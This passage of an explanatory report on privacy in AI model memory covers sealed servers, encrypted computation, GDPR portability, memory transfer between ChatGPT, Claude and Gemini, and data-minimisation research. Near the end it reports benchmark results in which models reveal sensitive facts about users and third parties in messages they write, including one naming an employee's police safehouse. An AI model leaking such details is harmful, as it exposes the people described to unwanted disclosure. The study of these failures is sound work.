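Apple's design accounts for physical attackers. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing them, fits a switch that detects tampering, and rechecks the machines on arrival. Its measures against targeting particular users limit what an attacker gains from one compromised server. In Google's data centres, Apple relies on the Intel and NVIDIA protections that the 2025 research undermined, so its requirement for two independent sources of attestation is especially important there. Google's own system relies on AMD processors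 and the physical security of its data centres.

Protected hardware can also have flaws that attackers can exploit without opening a server. Google Cloud announced one in Intel's firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's protection in April, after dealing with the AMD flaw. The makers can usually fix these flaws with an update. If the attestation includes the firmware version, a user's device can then refuse servers that haven't installed the update, as sol pbc's journal does.

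### Computing on encrypted data

A server could avoid the problem of physical attacks by never decrypting the request. Suppose the user's phone wants a server to multiply the secret number 4 by 3. The phone adds a random 10 and sends 14. The server, which cannot recover the 4 from the 14, returns 42, and the phone subtracts 3 × 10 to get 12.

This toy version has two defects. The phone has to know the server's multiplier, which for a language model would mean knowing its weights, and the method fails for more complicated operations. If the server squares 14 it gets 196, and the phone can't recover 4 × 4 by subtracting 10 × 10, because the result also includes a product of the secret and the random number. Homomorphic encryption, the general method for computing on encrypted data, solves both problems. But each operation adds a little random error to the encrypted numbers, and the server must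 repeatedly run a computationally heavy procedure to reduce it. Language models need an enormous number of multiplications, with steps in between that are hard to perform on encrypted data.

Estimates commonly put the slowdown for general computation on encrypted data at thousands of times or more, compared with a few per cent for protected hardware. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that now takes five seconds would take 83 minutes. Faster methods and special chips are reducing the slowdown, but computing on encrypted data is not yet a practical way to run a large assistant.

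Computing on encrypted data already works for narrow tasks. Apple uses a related technique, private information retrieval, to fetch ready-made images from a server without revealing which one the user wants. In a simple version with four images, the phone sends four encrypted numbers, three zeros and a one. The server multiplies each image by its number and adds the results, which leaves only the chosen image, still encrypted. This takes only multiplication and addition, but the server has to process every image, because skipping any would reveal something about the user's choice.

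With full encrypted computation, a user would not have to trust the chip maker or the owner of the building to keep the data secret. The user would still need some assurance that the server had run the promised model, because encryption alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### Who can still read the data

A sealed server that deletes each request has no past conversations for a court to demand. But a court or government might order the provider to change the software to record future requests. On Apple's system, the changed software would have to appear in the public log before phones would accept it, and the measures against targeting would make it hard to apply the change to one person. These safeguards offer protection against a secret order, but not against a law that openly requires every provider to keep records.

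None of these arrangements stops the assistant itself from putting the ulcer in an email to the caterer.

The table assumes that a sealed server works as designed, keeps nothing after it replies and leaves the chat history on the user's device.

| Who wants to read the data | Ordinary cloud | Sealed server | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Can read stored chats, within the company's own rules | Can't read requests through normal access, but someone who tampers with the hardware might | Have nothing to read, unless the software sends data back |
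| An intruder in the provider's systems | May reach years of stored chats | May reach some current requests after defeating the protections | Finds nothing there and has to attack the user's device |
| A court that issues an order to the provider | Can obtain stored chats and stop their deletion | Can obtain limited technical records, but no past conversations | Can obtain nothing from the provider, but may order the user to hand over the data |
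| A thief who can unlock the device | Can read whatever the signed-in account shows, until the user signs it out remotely | Can read the history on the device | Can read the history and notes on the device |

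## Moving memory between assistants, and who should own it

A user who keeps the record in their own store can connect a new assistant to it. Providers hold most people's records, so changing assistants means starting again or finding a way to transfer the record. Economists use the term "lock-in" for cases where switching is so difficult or expensive that customers stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave. After a year, an assistant may have stored details of a user's ulcer, family budget and preferred tone in emails. A better rival without this information can seem worse for the first few weeks.

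Companies trying to attract users from other assistants openly describe the difficulty of starting over. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells readers, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work." Google's *Make the switch*, by Sanglaji, says that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Both companies were advertising import tools, so they had reason to make the problem sound large.

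The list of saved memories may be the smaller part of what a user loses by switching assistants. The ChatGPT users with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 each, which a patient person could retype in an hour. Old conversations and the conclusions software has drawn from them are much harder to recreate, because no page lists them in full.

Lock-in weakens a user's bargaining position on other issues. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that safety rankings of chatbots help only people who can act on them. Similarly, when a provider changes its training policy or starts showing advertisements, users can refuse the new terms more easily if they can leave without losing a year of context.

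### The right to portability

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have "provided to" a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. Where technically feasible, they can have the first company send the data directly to the second. The right covers only automated processing based on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

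In guidelines from 2017, the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB interpreted "provided" fairly broadly, to include both what people type and what a service observes as they use it, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. The guidelines excluded what the company infers from those data. The user's message about the ulcer is therefore portable, while a guess about the user's income probably isn't.

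Much of an assistant's memory falls between these two cases. Most entries in Dash and colleagues' sample restated something the user had written, so a company would struggle to argue that the whole list is derived data. It could more plausibly argue for leaving out the inferences, or a summary that mixes facts with conclusions. The user can still ask to see the whole memory under the right of access, but that right doesn't require a format that another assistant can easily use.

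One argument for excluding derived data from transfers is that the company did the work of producing them, and a rival would get them for free. With assistants, however, losing the derived data may be what makes it hard for users to switch.

Article 20 would also stop applying if a company switched the legal basis for its memory feature from consent or contract to legitimate interests. The presumption that noyb reads into the Digital Omnibus could therefore weaken portability as well as deletion.

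Article 20 also requires that portability not harm other people's rights and freedoms. Under the 2017 guidelines, a company that receives the cousin's news as part of the user's record may not use it for its own purposes, such as marketing to the cousin. But the cousin has no say in the move. Article 20 does not require the new company to accept the data or the old company to delete its copy.

These limits help explain why the right has had little effect. Bird, Collins and colleagues conclude in *New data portability rights* that such rights generally play no major role in practice, for legal and technical reasons. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault (2026) blame poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between the services that would have to cooperate.

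The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a stronger duty on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates, such as Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Article 6(9) requires them to provide free tools for moving data and to give users, or companies the users authorise, continuous and real-time access to it. The duty covers data that users provided and data generated through their activity on the service, whatever the legal basis for processing it. That clearly includes a usage history, but whether it includes a profile that software inferred from the history is open to argument.

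The duty applies service by service, so a company can be a gatekeeper for its search engine but not for its assistant. The Act's list of service types includes search engines and virtual assistants but doesn't name chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe this duty only if the Commission designated one of their services.

### What moves between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Users may want to move two things, their past conversations and the memory that the assistant has built from them. Providers handle them separately.

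For conversations, OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file that can take up to seven days to arrive, with a download link that expires after 24 hours. The file includes a browser-based viewer. Users of ChatGPT's business versions can't export their own data, and an export can't recover deleted chats. Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries in recent exports, so the file probably contains the chat about the ulcer but not ChatGPT's notes on it.

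Anthropic, like Google, has users move memory by copying and pasting. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* asks the old assistant for every stored memory, unsummarised and in the user's own words where possible. Claude then turns the pasted answer into memory entries.

| Assistant | Taking conversations out | Taking memory out | Bringing in a record from elsewhere |
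|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ZIP file | Copy the summary, or ask ChatGPT to write out what it remembers | No dedicated tool for memory or chats, but users can upload a file and ask ChatGPT to save facts from it |
| Claude | ZIP file | Copy the entries, or ask Claude to write them out word for word | Pasted text, but no chat history |
| Gemini | Google's general download service, Takeout | Copy the summary, where available, or ask Gemini | Pasted text, and ZIP files of chats |

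Suppose the user moves from ChatGPT to Claude and wants the new assistant to know about the ulcer. The remark can get lost at two points. First, ChatGPT writes the list of memories itself, in reply to a prompt Anthropic supplies, and may leave the ulcer out. In the FORGETMENOT audit, ChatGPT listed fewer than half of the details it had stored when researchers asked generally what it remembered. Anthropic's prompt is more detailed and may retrieve more, but the user has no complete list to check the answer against.

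Second, Claude selects what to keep. Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Claude also leaves health information out of its memory files unless the user opts in, so the ulcer may well be lost in the transfer. The title of Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* overstates what the import does.

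Moving memory from Claude to ChatGPT takes more work than the reverse. OpenAI's help page about memory doesn't describe an import tool. In *換AI不用重教一次！*, the Taiwanese magazine BusinessNext (2026) tested a workaround. The user exports the Claude conversations, has Claude condense them into one text file, uploads that file to ChatGPT and asks it to save the useful facts one by one. Anthropic's export email leads to a file that contains only links, which the magazine warns readers not to share because they open the user's personal data. It found that full conversations can't move directly between the two products in either direction, though some settings and reusable task instructions can.

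Gemini accepts the most imported data. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five ZIP files of chats a day, each up to 5 GB, and continue old conversations in Gemini. Google was still promoting the feature on 19 November in *ICYMI* (2026). In spring 2026, however, Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. At that time, an Italian user had a legal right to export the chat about the ulcer from ChatGPT but couldn't use Google's tool to import it into Gemini.

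Imported chats come under the new company's rules. Google saves them in the user's activity record, which it uses to train its models, among other things. Someone who had turned off training in ChatGPT would have to turn it off in Gemini too before uploading their conversations. Otherwise, Google may train on private details in those chats, such as a cousin's pregnancy, that OpenAI wasn't training on.

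Providers give little help to users who want to move only part of the record. The Center for Democracy and Technology built an open-source tool, Selective Memory, to show what such help could look like. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own device and uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations about subjects such as health, money or location. The user then decides what to keep or black out. Few people will use the tool as it stands, because they must install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. Its keyword rules could also miss a sensitive chat that uses none of the expected words.

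The exported file is itself a risk. Tech and Social Cohesion calls a portable profile "a portable dossier" and gives the example of an activist carrying one on a phone through a checkpoint. For most people, the more likely danger is a ZIP file forgotten in the downloads folder of a shared computer.

The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes another route, a tool called context-use that runs locally and turns a ChatGPT archive into background information for a user's own agents. The initiative also worries that companies will go back to using people's data to lock them in. Bennett School (2025) considers the AI market fairly open for now, because users can usually download their conversations. As of late 2026, Google and Anthropic have built tools that help users switch to them, but no company offers a button that sends a complete memory to a competitor,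 which fits their commercial incentives.

*Better AI Data Rights*, by Van Alstyne, Parker and colleagues, proposes leaving the data where it is and giving users a right of "in situ" access, under which they bring another company's software to the data. Claude could then consult the record that OpenAI holds, with the user's permission, and there would be no second copy to go out of date. But the user could never really leave OpenAI, which is a serious drawback for someone who no longer trusts it. The Human Context Protocol would put the shared record outside both companies.

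### Property, inalienable rights or a duty of loyalty

One view is that memory should be the property of the person it describes. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) come close to this view, arguing that portability law still serves service providers more than individuals and should recognise data as fundamental to a person's identity. An owner could license the record for one purpose, refuse another and share in the revenue. The provider would hold the record much as a warehouse holds a customer's furniture, so if it went bankrupt, its creditors would have no claim to the record. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is selling its platform together with user records. Its users would have been in a much stronger position if they had owned those records.

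Treating users' data as their property is risky because they could sell it. A provider could write the transfer into its terms of service, and a user could permanently give away with one click what European users can now take back by withdrawing consent. Lawmakers could forbid such sales, but each restriction would make ownership look more like a set of rights that nobody can sign away.

EU law already treats control over personal data as a right that people cannot sign away. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the European Data Protection Board has written that such data are not a tradeable commodity. A user who lets a company use their data can withdraw permission the next day, and a contractual promise never to request deletion would not bind them. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* argues for extending this approach. It says the most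 important question in AI policy is whether users have fundamental rights over the data that personalise an assistant after training.

Such rights do little for people who don't use them. Each person has to act alone against a company that chose the defaults and knows far more about its own systems. Most organisations in the EDPB's review had received no erasure requests in two years. The provider can also keep earning money from a record that the user can't sell. Regulators may enforce duties such as data minimisation without waiting for a complaint, but that depends on their having the staff and the will.

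Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a third approach, based on the relationship between the user and the company. His 2016 article on information fiduciaries compared online companies that hold intimate data with doctors and lawyers. Clients have to tell these professionals their secrets and can't easily judge their work, so the law imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on them. The comparison suits a personal assistant better than a social network, because people ask an assistant for advice and expect it to act in their interest. A provider with a duty of loyalty could not let its assistant recommend a spicy restaurant to a user with an ulcer in return for payment from the restaurant.

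Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company whose profits come from exploiting its users' data can't be loyal to both them and its shareholders. They also feared that the label would make the business look respectable and draw attention away from breaking up dominant firms. Balkin answered that the law can put users first, as it already makes companies obey other rules that reduce their profits. That seems right as a matter of law, but a court would still have to decide what loyalty requires of an assistant, probably after the harm had happened. A duty of loyalty to the user also doesn't protect the cousin, and may encourage the assistant to use the cousin's news if that helps the user.

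Inalienable rights and a duty of loyalty complement each other for a personal assistant, because the duty protects users who never open the settings page. Full ownership is less compatible with either, since an owner who can sell everything can also sell those protections.

### A model of who keeps a memory accurate

Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, argue that who owns memory is the wrong question. A memory can serve many services at once without wearing out, because copying it costs almost nothing, but it does go out of date. If a memory records that a user has an ulcer, for example, only the user knows when it has healed, and the provider has to build software that asks about it or notices. The memory therefore stays accurate only if both the user and the provider keep working on it.

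In the model, a user and a provider share the income from licensing the memory to other services, such as booking sites. Every service that uses the memory also exposes the user to some harm, since accurate knowledge about a person can help a business exploit them. What each side gains from making the memory slightly better is its stake, and each side puts in effort in proportion to its stake:

user's stake = user's share of the income − harm

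provider's stake = provider's share of the income

yearly upkeep = a × user's stake + b × provider's stake

Here a and b measure how productive each side's effort is. The memory's quality decays by a fixed fraction each year, so in the long run it settles at the yearly upkeep divided by the decay rate.

In this invented example, a hundred services might buy access, and the most each would pay for one point of quality is spread evenly from €0 to €1. Each sale does the user €0.20 worth of harm. The user and the provider split the income equally, the user's effort is three times as productive as the provider's (a = 3, b = 1), and quality decays by a fifth each year.

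| For each point of quality | 30 services have access | 50 services have access |
|---|---|---|
| Price per service | €0.70 | €0.50 |
| Total income | €21.00 | €25.00 |
| Harm to the user | €6.00 | €10.00 |
| User's stake | €4.50 | €2.50 |
| Provider's stake | €10.50 | €12.50 |
| Yearly upkeep | 24 points | 20 points |
| Long-run quality | 120 points | 100 points |

When access widens from 30 services to 50, the extra 20 immediately get a memory whose quality is 120 points. But the user now gains less from keeping it accurate, so they put in less effort. The provider puts in more, but not enough to compensate, and quality gradually falls to 100. Chen and colleagues call this depletion and warn that policies that spread memory more widely, including portability, can raise access today but shrink the stock later.

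The result depends on the numbers. If the user's effort were only as productive as the provider's, yearly upkeep would be 15 points in both columns, and if it were less productive, wider access would improve the memory. Even with the table's numbers, wider access is not clearly a loss, because 50 services with a 100-point memory get more total use from it than 30 services with a 120-point memory. Chen and colleagues show only that overall welfare can fall under some conditions.

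How the user is paid also matters. Suppose the provider also pays the user €0.20 for each service, which cancels the harm. As access widens, the user's stake then rises from €10.50 to €12.50, while the provider's falls from €4.50 to €2.50. Upkeep rises from 36 points to 40, and the depletion disappears. A single payment for the whole memory would not have this effect, because once paid, the user would gain nothing more by correcting the memory.

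Sole ownership removes the other side's reason to make any effort. With 30 services and all the income going to the provider, the user bears only the €6 of harm and stops contributing, so upkeep is 21 points. If the user takes everything, the provider stops contributing, but upkeep is 45 points because this hypothetical user is so productive. The best division still leaves the provider something, because each additional unit of effort is harder for either side than the last. Here it gives the user €13.50 of the combined €15 stake and the provider €1.50. If the two were equally productive, each would get half.

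No division is perfect, because each side would make the ideal effort only if it received the full value that better memory creates, and they can't both receive all of it.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Chen and colleagues derived these results mathematically and tested them on a simulated economy with no real users or companies. Across 36 versions of the simulation, they compared the predicted direction of change in the stock with what happened. The two agreed at about 86% of the points they counted as informative, and at only 51% in the worst version. An earlier draft had reported almost 99%, which they traced to how they had selected the points. The test shows that the mechanism works when buyers' demand differs from what the formulas assumed, but it can't show how strong the effect is in real products.

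The claim that a non-owner makes no effort depends on the simplifying assumption that neither side benefits from the memory except by licensing it. But people use assistants because they want good answers. If an accurate memory were worth €10 per point to the user directly, the user would keep a stake of €4 even when the provider took all the income. Someone with an ulcer, for example, has a good reason to correct the entry without being paid. Adding this benefit to the analysis makes sole ownership less damaging, but it does not remove the depletion effect, because the benefit is the same however many services have access.

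Depletion also requires that users' own effort matters. Chen and colleagues say that if users contribute almost nothing to keeping their memories valid, the effect vanishes and ownership by the provider becomes the efficient arrangement. The evidence from ChatGPT is discouraging for their argument, since users had asked for only about 4% of the saved entries. But users also keep a memory accurate by mentioning in conversation that the ulcer has healed, which a count of requests doesn't include.

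The model reduces every harm to an amount of money and assumes both sides know how the memory will be used. It also measures portability by the number of services with access, which stays at one when a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude and deletes the old record. The warning about depletion therefore applies to copies that stay behind and to a market in which many companies license the same profile, but not to such a switch.

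The model has only one provider, which has no reason to offer portability because users who can leave easily have more bargaining power. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that declaring users the owners would change little unless regulators also required working exports and made people aware of how companies use their memories. They leave open whether competition could have the same effect. The import tools from Google and Anthropic suggest that it partly does, since companies benefit from making it easier to leave a rival's product.

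Of the cases the model excludes, Chen and colleagues are least comfortable leaving out memories that describe more than one person. They acknowledge that most real conversations concern several people and that one person's consent can't authorise the use of a record about all of them. An entry about the wedding dinner that mentions the cousin's pregnancy has at least two subjects, and the model offers no way to divide the rights between them.

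## How much an assistant needs to know

If an assistant never saves a detail such as a cousin's pregnancy, nobody has to decide who owns that entry, transfer it to another company or check that it was deleted. Data minimisation would ease many problems with assistant memory by keeping the record small. But it conflicts with the purpose of the feature, which is to adapt answers to the user, because an assistant can adapt only to what it knows about them.

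The data minimization principle allows a company to process only the data its purpose requires, so a broader purpose permits more data. A restaurant search needs only a few facts, but nearly any fact about a person will eventually be useful to an assistant meant to be helpful in general.

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, studied data minimisation in services that recommend films and places. They point out that "improving user experience" is generally too vague a purpose under the GDPR, and that personalisation itself may not qualify as one. They instead define the purpose as a level of performance, so the service should hold as little data as it can while performing nearly as well as it would with all the available data.

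### The trade-off in numbers

The same idea fits an assistant. Let M be everything in its memory and S the part it uses for one request. Each item i has a sensitivity s(i), and U(S) is the usefulness of the answer when the assistant sees only S. The assistant should

choose the S with the smallest total of s(i)

provided that U(M) − U(S) ≤ t

where t is the loss of usefulness that the user will tolerate.

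The numbers below are invented. With no stored items, the assistant's restaurant suggestions are worth 40 points out of 100.

| Stored item | Sensitivity | Usefulness it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner is for forty people on 12 June | 1 | 30 |
| Prefers mild food | 1 | 10 |
| Has an ulcer | 6 | 12 alone, 2 on top of "prefers mild food" |
| Cousin is pregnant | 8 | 15 |
| Earns €48,000 a year | 5 | 3 |

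Sharing all five items gives 100 points of usefulness at a sensitivity of 21. If the user tolerates a loss of 5 points, the best choice is to share only the dinner details, the preference for mild food and the pregnancy, which gives 95 points at a sensitivity of 10. With a tolerance of 20, the user can also withhold the pregnancy, which leaves 80 points at a sensitivity of 2. A user who tolerates no loss has to share everything except the preference for mild food, which the ulcer already implies.

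Rewording an item can work better than dropping it. If the assistant replaces "cousin is pregnant" with "some dishes without raw fish", which has a sensitivity of 1 and is equally useful, the user gets 95 points at an overall sensitivity of 3. In practice, the reworded item may be less useful, because a chef who knew about the pregnancy might also leave out cured ham, which doctors often advise pregnant women to avoid.

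The effect of removing one item also depends on which others remain. Removing the mild food from the full set doesn't lower the score, and removing the ulcer lowers it by 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 12. Software that tested each item separately would wrongly predict only a small drop from removing both.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, found such effects in 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. Removing a health detail together with an interest or belief lowered the quality score by about 6 points more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. They call this synergy and explain it as a broken chain of reasoning. The same effect occurs when two details can substitute for each other, as the ulcer and the mild food do. Sensitivities don't simply add up either, because the mild food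 hints at the ulcer.

The calculation changes when the assistant's purpose is general helpfulness, because it then has to account for every future request. The assistant has to keep almost everything if no single answer may get much worse. If only the average matters, it can drop facts that are seldom useful, but its answers will be worse on the rare occasions when those facts matter. For example, an assistant that no longer knows about a user's stomach ulcer might recommend ibuprofen, which can make the ulcer bleed.

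### The early test on film ratings

Biega and colleagues defined minimisation in two ways. The first requires average quality across all users to stay within a set distance of the quality with full data, and the second requires this for each user.

The researchers tested the idea on film ratings from about 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. The system learned from all the ratings of 70% of these people. It received only a few ratings from each of the other 30% and had to predict others that the researchers had held back.

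Withholding most of the ratings reduced accuracy only slightly on average. With the more accurate of two recommendation methods, the typical error in a predicted rating was 0.818 stars when the system used all the data, 0.828 when it used 15 randomly chosen ratings per person (withholding 79% of the data), and 0.876 when it used one. With a single rating, the quality of the top ten recommendations did not measurably change. The other method, which looks for people with similar tastes, lost more accuracy.

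Some people's recommendations became much less accurate, which these averages don't show. The overall spread of errors looked much the same with less data, but different people were at each point in it. In most of the tests, characteristics such as the number or variety of someone's ratings explained little of the difference, so a company couldn't easily have predicted who would be worse off. In Biega and colleagues' data, the largest losses tended to fall on people whose recommendations had been accurate, which suggests the opposite of their conclusion that underserved users lose most.

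The experiment also makes data minimisation look more effective than it is. The system could work with little data from some people because it had full data on the rest. Three of the ten possible ratings also made up 61% of the total, so a cautious guess was rarely far off.

*What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) builds on this work and argues against giving every user the same data limit, because the amount needed depends on the user. An assistant that saved the same fifteen facts about everyone might do well on average but badly for a person with three allergies.

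An assistant can minimise the personal data it handles when it writes a memory, when it uses one, and when it sends a request to a model on someone else's server.

### When the assistant writes a memory

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied what an assistant should leave out of its memory, while most memory research focuses on what it should keep. They surveyed 146 US adults who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and collected 179 such incidents. Three researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories.

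Some categories match those that privacy laws protect, such as health, ethnic background and beliefs. Others don't appear on most legal lists, including negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable moments and tensions with colleagues or friends. The categories also divide subjects more finely than legal lists do. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for a new job while still employed. One category covers private information about relatives, so the cousin's news is included even though the cousin never used the assistant.

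The researchers then built FENCE, a gate between conversations and memory. It protects all 15 categories unless the user unticks some. A small model on the user's computer checks each message, and if it finds a protected subject, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use the information to answer in that conversation. FENCE also deletes the conversation after 24 hours, unless the user sets a longer period or marks the conversation to be kept.

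In the wedding request, FENCE should recognise both the ulcer and the pregnancy. Both would then disappear from memory, along with the preference for mild food and the guest count of forty. The restaurant suggestions would disappear a day later. One participant objected that this was too coarse, because a long-running chat may contain months of unrelated material. Fiction was another problem, because a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

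Fifteen people tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary memory controls, in varying order. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE remembered and why, and the median score for this was 4.5 with FENCE and 3.5 with ordinary controls. Ratings for trust and ease of use were also higher with FENCE. Mental effort was slightly lower, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. All fifteen had previously wanted an AI to forget something, and each spent only about an hour with a prototype, so the study is better evidence that such people like the idea than that it would work over a year.

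The gate depends on its model recognising what is sensitive. On 1,300 messages the researchers had labelled, the local model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught 82% of the protected subjects, and 68% of its flags were correct. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which runs on a server, caught 94%, and 66% of its flags were correct. More than three quarters of the test messages were deliberately drawn from the protected categories, so a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong in everyday chats. The user loses a useful memory with each wrong flag.

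FENCE also doesn't limit what the provider receives. The prototype sent each conversation to Gemini for an answer, and the researchers chose not to examine what a provider might do with the text.

### When the assistant uses a memory

Even a fact that belongs in memory can be wrong for a particular message. The usual framework for such cases is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Five things describe a flow:

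- the subject, the person whom the information concerns;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent.

When a cousin emails the family about being pregnant, the cousin is the subject and the sender, the relatives are the recipients, and the unspoken terms are that the news stays in the family. If an assistant then tells a caterer that a named guest is pregnant, the information is the same but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. Asking for some dishes without raw fish would respect the cousin's expectations much better. Dividing facts into public and private can't explain this, because the pregnancy was never a secret within the family.

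Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, turned the framework into a test. They invented ten people with about 147 stored facts each and asked models to write messages on their behalf in some 46 situations, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5, playing people with different attitudes to privacy, decided which facts each message needed and which it should withhold. The researchers kept only the decisions that all these versions agreed on. By those decisions, a message needed 7 facts on average and should have withheld 84.

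The test produces two scores. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model includes. The violation score is the share of sensitive facts that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, across all situations and five attempts at each. It describes what leaks over prolonged use, so a score of 25% does not mean that a quarter of messages contain a leak.

Small risks add up under this measure. If a model has a probability p of revealing a particular fact in one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is

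1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message carries an independent 1% risk of a privacy violation, the chance of at least one violation in 40 messages is 33%. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% with five attempts at each task.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, ran the test on newer models in June 2026.

| Model | Tested | Violations | Completeness |
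|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2025 | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | November 2025 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | November 2025 | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 2.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 16.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | June 2026 | 44.7% | 47.4% |

The newer commercial models look much better, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The original labels were never public, so Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 produce new ones, and GPT-5.5 then got the best violation score of any model they tested. Some labels are also doubtful, such as those marking an applicant's therapy attendance as something a university admissions committee needs to know. GPT-5.5 also leaves out more than half of the facts it had marked as necessary.

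On another test, PrivacyLens, GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 39.8% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.1%. These figures may be too high, because PrivacyLens sometimes counts information the recipient had asked for as a leak. Still, some failures are clear. In one of Tamber and colleagues' own scenarios, a manager asked for a message giving the personnel director only a general reason for an employee's absence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection.

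People don't fully agree on these judgements either, so no model can match everyone's norms. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to compare pairs of messages, and two people agreed about 78% of the time on whether a message leaked something. By training small models on these judgements, the researchers reduced one model's violations on *CIMemories* from 33.4% to 25.4%, while its completeness rose by 3 points.

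Telling a model to be careful is less effective. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it revealed fewer sensitive facts but also left out more necessary ones. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with little loss of necessary facts. Training a model to be more helpful may make it volunteer stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026).

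Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, try grouping the same memories by subject instead of giving the model one long list. A simpler remedy is to store less. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful facts constant and added facts that a message should withhold, violations rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

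### When a request leaves the device

A small model on the user's device can remove or blur details before the request reaches a larger remote model. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much such a model could remove. Their software starts with the most heavily censored version of a prompt and restores details step by step, in order of sensitivity, until a version gets an acceptable answer. It can keep each detail, generalise it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. Afterwards, it puts the real details back into the answer.

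Strong models needed few of the personal details in users' prompts. On everyday prompts with GPT-5, the software could delete 85.7% of these details and generalise another 8.6%, but with a very small model it had to keep 69.7%. A capable model probably fills in missing context better, which suggests that users can tell the best remote models less than they do.

The method measures the minimum a model needs to know, but it doesn't protect privacy by itself. It tests a censored prompt by comparing the resulting answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the remote model has already seen everything. A practical tool has to guess in advance which details matter. When the researchers asked models to do this, the models usually shared more than necessary, and even strong ones did poorly.

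The details in this experiment were mostly names, places, dates and occupations. Removing a signed-in user's name does little to protect them, since the provider knows which account sent the request. Removing the cousin's name does more, because the provider may have no other way to identify the cousin. To keep the ulcer from the provider, the local model has to detect that the illness itself is sensitive and that the restaurant search doesn't need it.

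For this job, Liu and colleagues trained Veilmind-4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It finds sensitive statements, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and later works the withheld details back into the remote model's answer. They tested it on 200 prompts in two settings.

In the setting that favours quality, another model judged 86.8% of the answers at least as good as the unprotected ones and the rest worse. In the setting that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the remote model. A user shouldn't expect both results at once. Part of the leakage occurred because the model extracting the sensitive statements found only about 73% of them.

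For tasks that depend on facts, replacing a health detail with an invented one gave much worse answers than deleting it, by 14 points on the grading scale. The remote model took the invented illness as true, so if the local model turned an ulcer into a migraine, the advice about painkillers could be dangerous. In personal conversations, replacement did slightly better than deletion because the remote model could still respond with sympathy.

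*P2Skill* (2026) uses a local model to replace each identifying detail with a short, vague description such as "a company", which avoids introducing false facts. The model then restores the original details in the answer. *Need to Know* (2026) trains a small model to remove sensitive material that the task doesn't require. Both methods still rely on a small model to determine what a larger one needs.

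### What personalisation adds, and where it harms

Memory helps with some work. *PiSAs* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol agents that act for several people at once. Memory made their work 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more complete, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. But the agents also broke the rules on who may see what more often, with the breach rate rising from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. These shared tasks involved keeping track of a lot, so memory may help less with a restaurant search.

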